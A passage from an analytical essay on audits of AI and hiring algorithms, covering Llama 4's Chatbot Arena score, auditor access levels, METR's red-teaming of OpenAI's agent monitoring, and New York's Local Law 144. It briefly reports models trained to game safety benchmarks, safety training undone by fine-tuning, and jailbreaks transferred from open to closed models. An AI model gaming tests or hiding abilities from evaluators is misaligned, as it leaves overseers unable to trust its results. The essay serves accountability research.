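The European Union was negotiating its AI Act in April 2023. The Act's first draft based most duties on how people used a system, for example to screen job applicants, so it largely exempted the developers of general-purpose models. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU's AI Act* (2023) that these developers should have duties too. According to the AI Now Institute, researchers from AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and Yale led the brief with an independent researcher, and it had more than 50 other signatories.

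The brief's fifth point was that the law should not endorse narrow methods of evaluation, because this could lead to a "superficial checkbox exercise". One of its examples was facial recognition, where a product could be highly accurate across a whole benchmark but much less accurate for racial and gender minorities. Language models would be even harder to evaluate, since researchers had agreed on very few measures and nobody could test every use.

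This lesson comes more from *Gender Shades* than from *Saving Face*. The brief warned that benchmarks could hide failures and that laws could turn testing into a formality. It did not discuss tests for dangerous capabilities or predict that developers would train their models to do well on particular tests and neglect the rest. The claim that frontier developers will improve selectively is therefore an inference from the facial analysis audits, though a fairly natural one, since Gebru co-wrote both of those papers and the brief.

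The signatories did not want less testing. They asked for:

- rigorous scrutiny before release, with developers answerable for their data and design choices;
- standard documentation of models, as one step in a broader evaluation;
- tests for bias that covered many characteristics and took account of local conditions;
- wide consultation on standards, including with civil society and researchers outside industry;
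- no escape for developers who simply wrote a disclaimer ruling out risky uses.

People who worried mainly about catastrophic risks also signed, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote GovAI's reply to NTIA two months later. So distrust of narrow tests extended beyond the critics of algorithm audits.

A law has to require something specific enough to enforce, but if it names a benchmark, developers can work to that benchmark. If it requires only "broad" evaluation, a developer can do very little and call it broad. The brief left this problem to whoever would write the standards.

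### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Two years later, Meta gave a clear example of a developer trying to score well on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena lets visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses these votes to score the models. By 2025, companies and journalists were treating it as the standard ranking of AI models, although it measures what voters like, not whether a model is safe.

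Meta released Llama 4 that April. It said in its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the ranking. The downloadable version was different, and it ranked 32nd when the site's operators, then called LMArena, tested it. They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers tended to be longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters.

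In its defence, Meta said it experimented with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

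Developers could also test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish a score only for the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions there in March, the month before the launch.

This practice can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, because only a limited number of people vote. Suppose that 27 identical versions have a true score of 1400, and that luck gives their results a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest result will average about 1420, so a developer who publishes it gains about 20 points without improving anything.

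Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the operators now call themselves, answered that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It also said that the advantage disappears as new people vote on the released model, since the luck does not repeat. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The simulations by Singh and colleagues gave far higher figures, but these depended on how much variation they assumed between versions. Their paper also reports the figures inconsistently, giving 100 points from ten versions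 in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's argument about the size of the advantage is more convincing. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with Meta and Arena was defending its own ranking.

The main issue with Maverick is probably whether it has improved at anything besides winning votes, rather than whether it got lucky. A model that suits voters' tastes will win more votes, and new voters will confirm the result.

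Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often each copy beat a rival model on 500 difficult questions from the site, and how it scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
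| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies' success on the Arena questions more than doubled, while their exam scores fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an AI judge had picked the winners instead of human voters, so the gain might be smaller in the real ranking. The experiment reproduces the pattern from *Saving Face* under controlled conditions, with a large gain on one test and none on another, but it doesn't show that Meta trained Llama 4 this way.

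The downloadable Maverick was still a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking when Meta released it. But buyers who relied on the launch announcement had reason to expect a better model.

### Selective results on safety

Meta was competing for popularity, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capabilities has more reason to want accurate results. But developers also want good safety scores for their reputation, and there is little evidence about how they get those scores. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, said it was hard to tell whether companies' training had simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report results on.

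Many developers avoid the question by publishing no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 of the 857 models (3.6%) that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results at or before launch. The figure probably understates how often these companies publish results now, because it includes models from as early as 2021, before such tests had become central to AI policy. The companies may also have tested more models privately. Outsiders have no way to find out whether they withheld bad results or never ran the tests.

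### Is improvement on a test still improvement?

Defenders of narrow tests can reply that fixing a tested harm is better than fixing nothing. This is true of the facial analysis audits. IBM's software was about half as likely to mislabel a darker-skinned woman in 2018 as in 2017, and that was no less of an improvement if other products were still bad at guessing her age. A broad audit that named no company and no task might have achieved less.

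LMArena made a similar argument for private testing when it rejected the findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to The Decoder, it said that if such testing helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, that is "a positive thing". The argument is weaker here than for face labelling, where an error in the test is the same kind of error that a customer would encounter. A vote is only a rough sign that an answer was useful, and a model can win votes with length and emoticons.

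Most frontier safety tests are also indirect. A list of questions about dangerous viruses, for example, stands in for the help that a model might give to someone planning an attack. A developer that trains its model to refuse these questions makes it safer only if the model also refuses when people ask in other ways. Otherwise, the danger remains and the test no longer reveals it, because the score is the same in both cases.

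Evaluators can distinguish broad improvement from improvement only on what is tested by changing the test. *Saving Face* used new photographs and new tasks, and found that Microsoft's improvement held up on the photographs but did not extend to guessing age. Frontier evaluators could likewise keep some questions secret, rewrite others and test for related dangers that no published test covers. Outsiders cannot judge secret questions, but a fixed public list, like the 21 challenges at DEF CON, lets developers prepare for the test.

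Selective publication is easier to deal with. Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every version a developer submits, including those it never releases, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena did not agree to either, but promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until another 2,000 people had voted on that model.

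## Access that the company can grant or refuse

Anyone could buy the facial analysis software that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. The developer of a frontier model controls access to it before release, and afterwards most customers see only its answers. The developer also decides what else to show an examiner, for how long and on what terms.

### What an examiner can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrowed its terms for kinds of access from software testing. With black-box access, an examiner sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer does. White-box access lets the examiner inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes while producing an answer. It also lets the examiner train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and might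 include the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The paper added "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the model.

| What the company opens up | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Show that the model can do something harmful, though finding nothing proves little |
| Some internals, such as word probabilities | Search for harmful inputs more efficiently |
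| All internals, with further training | Build stronger attacks, and check whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed |
| Training data | Look for illegal or biased material, and check whether the model saw the test questions in advance |
| Internal documents | Compare what the company did with what its safety policy says |
| Staff | Ask how people really made a decision, and get help with running the tests |

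Further training matters because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An examiner who can retrain the model, instead of only asking it questions and seeing it refuse, can find out what it would do if someone stole the weights and removed its safeguards.

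Their example of what access to internals adds is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An examiner who can only query the model can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. This can catch sycophancy but can't rule it out, since a question the examiner didn't ask might trigger it. An examiner with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal numerical values contain information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But the tools for reading these values are imperfect, so the examiner could miss information that is there.

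Help from a company's staff can improve a test and also compromise it. After reading the final report on ARC Evals's test of its model, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Companies know best how to get their models to perform at their limit. But a company that knows the methods can prepare for them, so the Northeastern auditors told pymetrics as little as they could about theirs.

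### Whether queries are enough

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked almost entirely by asking the models questions. Casper and colleagues thought this too weak. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every million conversations. An auditor who tries 10,000 conversations at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 100 cases in that time. Skilled auditors don't choose inputs at random, but their results then depend on how well they guess.

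They also argued that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers and leave the biased reasoning in place. Poor audits, including black-box ones, could then increase trust without justification and enable "safety- or ethics-washing". This argument applies the audit-washing charge directly to state-of-the-art models rather than inferring it from hiring software.

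Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, answered within weeks in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She said she didn't rely on made-up inputs. She used all the historical data she could get, from companies or from regulators who insisted on it, and looked at how a system had treated real people. If an audit found that the system treated Black patients badly, it had succeeded. She thought the engineers who would fix the problem should find its cause, and that an auditor paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She also thought explanations of algorithms were almost always nonsense, and she did not care about a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passed a good set of tests.

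This dispute is partly about terminology. O'Neil does not look inside the algorithm, but she uses records of real decisions, which customers don't get. Casper and colleagues would probably count those records as outside-the-box access, so both sides want the company to provide more than the ability to query its system.

Scholars disagree about whether an auditor needs to know why a system behaves as it does. For hiring tools, O'Neil, who thinks the auditor does not, has the better case. The Northeastern auditors read pymetrics's source code and passed it, while the 2026 study of real applicants found failures by examining records of what the models had recommended. Those records were enough to show that one group was getting fewer interviews, even without an understanding of the models' reasoning.

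Her method doesn't work well on a frontier model before release, because there are no records of its use. The examiner has to invent the inputs, which is the weakness Casper and colleagues started from. After release, an examiner with enough records could find the one-in-a-million failure. But records of harmless conversations are weak evidence about an ability that nobody has tried to use yet. Consistently good results are also less reassuring when a single exception could kill many people.

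Casper and colleagues acknowledged that white-box access has limits too. Researchers could not yet explain in detail how the most advanced models worked, and some query-based attacks on language models were about as good as those that used the models' internals. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by designing them on open models and then trying them on these closed ones. An examiner without white-box access to a closed model can therefore get some of the benefits of that access by working on open models.

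Both sides also had a stake in the answer. O'Neil's firm does black-box audits, and three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models and would gain from deeper access. Developers had a stake as well. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated.

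Companies reasonably fear leaks, since a stolen model could be worth a great deal of money and dangerous if misused. Casper and colleagues suggested letting examiners test a model remotely without being able to copy it, or test it on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site. Confidentiality contracts could address the remaining risk. Developers already rely on them for their own employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire.

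### The terms of the contract

Frontier evaluators with deep access can still have little to tell the public, because they usually owe the company confidentiality, as hired auditors of algorithms do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), they negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each developer, and regulators and the public rarely see its terms on scope, access or publication. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so it is usually unclear whether they are free to discuss their work.

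Time is the most obvious constraint. Testing periods rarely last longer than a few weeks and often last only days. Testers lose some of that time when the company limits how many questions they can send per minute, or changes the model partway through so that earlier results no longer apply. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that testers who work with a model's internals would probably need more than 20 business days.

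Companies also often refuse to promise that they won't train on the testers' questions, which could spoil the same test for the next model.

Review before publication can protect a company's secrets or give it a chance to soften the findings. The pymetrics contract allowed review to protect secrets but not to soften the findings. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also went through a review. Lucas Sato, who worked on it, listed what METR had redacted: some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this had changed the conclusions or the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

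That is a fair defence, and listing the cuts is better than hiding them. Readers still have to take METR's word for it, because the evidence is in the missing passages. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it read the unredacted version and could then tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable. This kind of outside review makes redaction much less suspicious, provided the company can't edit the reviewer's verdict.

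A company can also withdraw from an evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under the terms, no company could veto the report, but redactions were allowed and a company could leave without any public notice. METR may not have been able to start the pilot without these concessions, but they mean that readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left. If a company can leave late enough, an unannounced exit is nearly as useful to it as a veto.

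### Testing without permission

Someone who dislikes these terms can test a released model as an ordinary customer. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined what happens to those who do this at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They read the companies' policies and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024.

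A safety researcher trying to make a model produce something harmful looks just like a customer who wants the harmful thing. Researchers who tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied copyrighted works lost several paid accounts without a refund. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended researchers' accounts, though suspensions in general seemed quite rare. At DEF CON, by contrast, the companies supplied special access so that no one would be banned for asking questions that broke the rules.

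Another worry is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. Social media platforms had used it to threaten researchers whose data collection broke the platforms' terms. American courts have since narrowed the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a court ruled that researchers did not break it by using fake accounts to check whether online algorithms discriminated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are entitled to information do not break the law merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research.

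A researcher who uses an ordinary account to get a chatbot to say something vile has arguably broken only the company's terms of service. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the legal position was still unclear enough to discourage people, especially those whose findings might threaten a developer's interests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection for good-faith security research, and it was unclear whether any of the six developers extended this to research on harmful answers.

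These researchers also see less than they might need. Developers commonly allowed customers to ask the model questions and do some retraining, but rarely offered it without its safety training or without the filters around it. Leading developers did not share their training data. People found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind some image generators, and they could examine it only because it was public. None of the six companies shared information about how people used their models, which is the closest chatbot equivalent to the records O'Neil relies on.

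### Who the companies let in

AI Now's 2023 chapter on algorithmic accountability called developers gatekeepers. Harrington and Vermeulen cited it when they applied the point to large models, and found that companies could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Inflection invited outside testers in bioengineering because it considered the field high-risk. OpenAI admitted that its testers for GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and later recruited more widely. Researchers in an earlier study had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

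This shows that a company can choose research that suits it, but it doesn't show that the company does so to avoid bad news. A developer worried about biological weapons should invite biologists. But someone who wants to study a harm that isn't on the company's list has to persuade the company first.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reached similar conclusions from a review of published research and interviews with 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. The institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, held the interviews between January and April 2024. Its researchers found that evaluations were voluntary and subject to company discretion, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. They thought many evaluations served corporate needs or academic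 curiosity better than the public's interests.

Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this problem is, but the British government also had trouble getting access. In 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta agreed to let its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, test models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving it access. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries, and asked how the tests worked and how long they would take. Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests. If companies didn't reliably give access to a government they had promised it to, a university department had little chance of getting it.

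Both studies proposed taking the decision about access away from the company. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to run a programme for researchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute still considered evaluations worth developing and wanted governments to certify assessors and ensure they had access to the model, the data and information about the company.

### How much access for how much confidence

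*Frontier AI Auditing* set out a scale of access with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The paper's contributors came from more than 20 organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so some of them would probably carry out the audits they describe.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
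| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; selected documents; some staff | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; safety documents and records of decisions; staff from across the company | The parts examined are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All internals; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
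| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data and hardware as well; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has tampered with the hardware supply or invented an unknown way to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. Only an AAL-3 auditor could expect to discover a large training run that the company had kept secret.

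Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which they considered the best existing practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. These are small sums for a leading developer, so at these two levels the company's willingness is a bigger obstacle than its budget.

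The scale would make it harder for a company to pass off a short test as a thorough one, but it could also help a company do so. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries. If a company issued a press release announcing a "successful frontier AI audit" without stating the level, it would repeat what HireVue did with ORCAA's report.

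Scholars of algorithmic accountability borrowed a useful rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal rather than leave the question open. The company could still keep the auditor out, but it could no longer get a clean report that way.

In January 2026, most outside evaluators still had only the access ordinary users had. A few had seen models early, read some of their written reasoning or used versions without safety training. *Expanding External Access* reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, but argued that companies could easily offer better access than they usually did.

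Some evaluators got much more access that year. For METR's three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring, Rein and Kaufman had access to internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, a claim that METR has not evaluated, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

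On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, who would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But in September, after Anthropic made a similar promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz argued that the agreements fell short of that. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible.

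## Audits without standards, enforcement or a duty to act

Even an assessor who works inside the company needs a standard to measure it against. Restaurant inspections show what else an audit needs. The health code sets the maximum temperature for a fridge, the city sends inspectors whether or not the owner invites them, and a kitchen that fails badly enough has to close. Inspectors would have only their own opinions without the code, and owners could ignore the code if nobody came to check. If a filthy kitchen could stay open, the inspection would help only the diners who read the report.

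By 2023, critics were already saying that standards, enforcement and a duty to act were mostly missing from algorithm audits. The best evidence came afterwards, from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. AI Now had expected audits to become a checkbox exercise, and researchers could now check whether that happened under a real audit law. The law covers hiring software, so applying its lessons to frontier models is an inference.

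### Facebook's civil rights audit

In an older case, Facebook's civil rights audit, the auditors were capable and outspoken, but the company had no duty to follow their advice. According to Relman Colfax's *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020), the audit began in 2018 with Facebook's cooperation, at the urging of civil rights groups and some members of Congress. The company hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. Their third and final report came out in July 2020 and covered elections, content moderation, advertising, privacy, the company's workforce and bias in its algorithms.

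Facebook's auditors said the company had made "vexing and heartbreaking decisions" that were serious setbacks for civil rights, according to WGBH's *Report Slams Facebook for Vexing and Heartbreaking Decisions on Political Speech* (2020). Facebook had left up posts by President Trump that they believed clearly broke its rules on hateful and violent speech and on voter suppression. They also objected to its policy of not fact-checking politicians.

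Facebook's chief operating officer, Sandberg (2020), wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, on the company's website, that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but that "we won't make every change they call for". She then repeated most of their criticisms and listed changes Facebook had made during the audit, such as broader rules against voter suppression and a promise to hire a civil rights leader. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit finds Facebook decisions have caused serious setbacks* (2020) reported that civil rights leaders who had met Facebook's executives the day before doubted the company would carry out the recommendations, because it had overlooked suggestions in the earlier reports.

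They were too pessimistic, at least by Meta's count. Meta (2023) reported that, as of March 2023, it had implemented or was continuing to work on 97 of the audit's 117 recommendations and action items. Another 11 were in progress, three were under evaluation and Meta had declined six.

Meta's pace is harder to judge. In 2021 it reported 65 recommendations as implemented and 42 as "in progress or ongoing", according to Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes*. The 2023 figure of 97 counts ongoing work together with finished work, whereas the 2021 figures counted it with unfinished work, so some of the increase of 32 may come from reclassified recommendations rather than newly finished ones. The number Meta declined rose from two to six.

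Counting recommendations also treats them as equal, though some matter far more than others. The recommendations Meta had not committed to in 2021 included changes related to algorithmic bias. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) commended the company for examining itself closely but warned that "an audit alone does not fix problems" of discrimination and hate.

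A law that forced Facebook to do whatever its auditors said would be hard to defend, because many people would object to a law firm deciding which of a president's posts the public could see. A milder duty would require the company to respond publicly to every recommendation by a deadline, give reasons for each refusal, and let the auditors check whether it had done what it claimed. Facebook did some of this voluntarily, but the auditors' work ended in 2020, and Meta then assessed its own progress.

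### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, at least on paper. An employer or employment agency that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

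The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law therefore doesn't cover a recruiter's use of a tool if the recruiter gives the score and the interview equal weight. Two employers can buy identical software and only one will need an audit.

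The city chose to keep this loophole. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the final version of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry commenters wanted to keep it.

The auditor's calculations are simple. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The law requires these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

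The median is a convenient place to draw the line, but an employer with many applicants may interview only the top few. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that employers set their own cut-offs and that the required measures do not reflect how they use the tools. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
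|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored above the median | 480 | 520 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 10% | 70 | 130 | 0.54 |

The law would require this employer to publish a figure of 0.92. But if the employer interviewed only the top 10% of applicants, Black applicants would get interviews at little more than half the rate of white applicants.

The law also sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.54 complies by publishing it and can go on using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to fix a biased tool. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then buy fairer ones. An applicant who reads a bad audit can ask for a human to review the application instead, but the employer usually does not have to agree.

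### Looking for the audits

This only works if applicants can find the audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for them in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings.

Students checked 391 employers, of which 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. In a long disclaimer posted with its audit, one employer said that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

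An employer with no audit visible on its website might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit but kept it private, hidden the report somewhere on its website, or sent its notices by email. Some of these are violations and some are legal, but an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". The figures therefore don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't count those that don't because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

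The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Even so, a regulator would face the same problem as the researchers, because it would also start from web pages with no audit posted.

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but took it down before the study began. It did not answer when the researchers asked about the audit, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

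An employer could have a sensible reason to hide a bad result. A full year of fines at the top daily rate comes to $547,500, and the employer pays only if the city notices the violation. A published ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a rejected applicant or the EEOC could use in a discrimination case, which could cost much more. Lawyers might well advise a client with a bad audit to break New York's Local Law 144. The law does not require employers to fix a tool that gets a bad result. A law with a pass mark might make them even keener to hide bad results, but it would also give them a reason to fix the tool.

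### Auditors without a rulebook

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom provided services under the law. They found that the auditors disagreed about what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others got companies ready for an audit, advised them on how to reduce bias, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Two people who offered such services rejected being called "auditors".

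The law requires only that an auditor be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. It does not require a licence or any training. According to the interviews, some employers had another department do the audit because they considered it independent enough. Many auditors already had a relationship with the client. Some thought advising a client was compatible with auditing it, while others pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

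The auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. One interviewee described having to be quite aggressive with a vendor to get the data. One client had no information about applicants' sex and assumed that half were men and half were women, because that is roughly the split in the US population. Assigning sex to applicants at random in this way would give men and women nearly equal selection rates no matter how biased the tool was.

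Even an auditor with good data could choose a flattering sample, because the city's guidance included almost nothing about how to pick one. One auditor admitted that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do so, but nobody could check.

These accounts come from a small group, and auditors have a commercial interest in clearer rules that would bring them more work. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the rules before the city adopted them. Still, the interviewees were criticising a law that had created a market for their services, and most liked its aims. One called it "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said the audits had got clients to document and discuss how their systems worked.

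AI Now's doubts about standards thus look half right. The auditors had no agreed standard for their own conduct or for choosing data. They did have a fairly exact formula, but they did not always follow it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits they studied contained at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the legal definition because the auditor has to divide by the highest rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when looking for the highest rate.

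### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, from the ACLU and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, which looked at 386 ratios in 13 different reports and found only nine below 0.8. Most of the difference may come from what each team counted. If a report contains 30 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, then about half of all reports will contain at least one low ratio:

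1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

Employers published some unfavorable results, which counts against the simplest version of the audit-washing charge, that they publish only favorable audits. But under Local Law 144, an impact ratio of 0.7 had the same legal effect as a ratio of 1.

The larger worry is that the published ratios could be far from the true ones. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. For example, an auditor might know of 50 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 30, while another 50 applicants did not state their race. The known selection rate for Black applicants is 60%. But if the other 50 were all Black, the true rate would be 30% if the tool rejected them all and 80% if it selected them all. If the most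 successful group also had a rate of 60%, the published ratio would be 1, but the true ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 1.33.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The method deliberately makes an extreme assumption, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The true number of failures could be even lower, because both figures are worst cases under their assumptions, and readers could not determine it from the published audits.

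About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another set of test data gave every group an identical selection rate. Employers can also pool their records, and the reports often did not say how much of the data came from the employer named on them.

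People still made broad claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. These cases fit the definition of audit-washing. Some of the news coverage in 2023 also fits, to a lesser degree, because it told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias.

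The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool that is still in use. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers had to save copies themselves.

### How the city enforced the law

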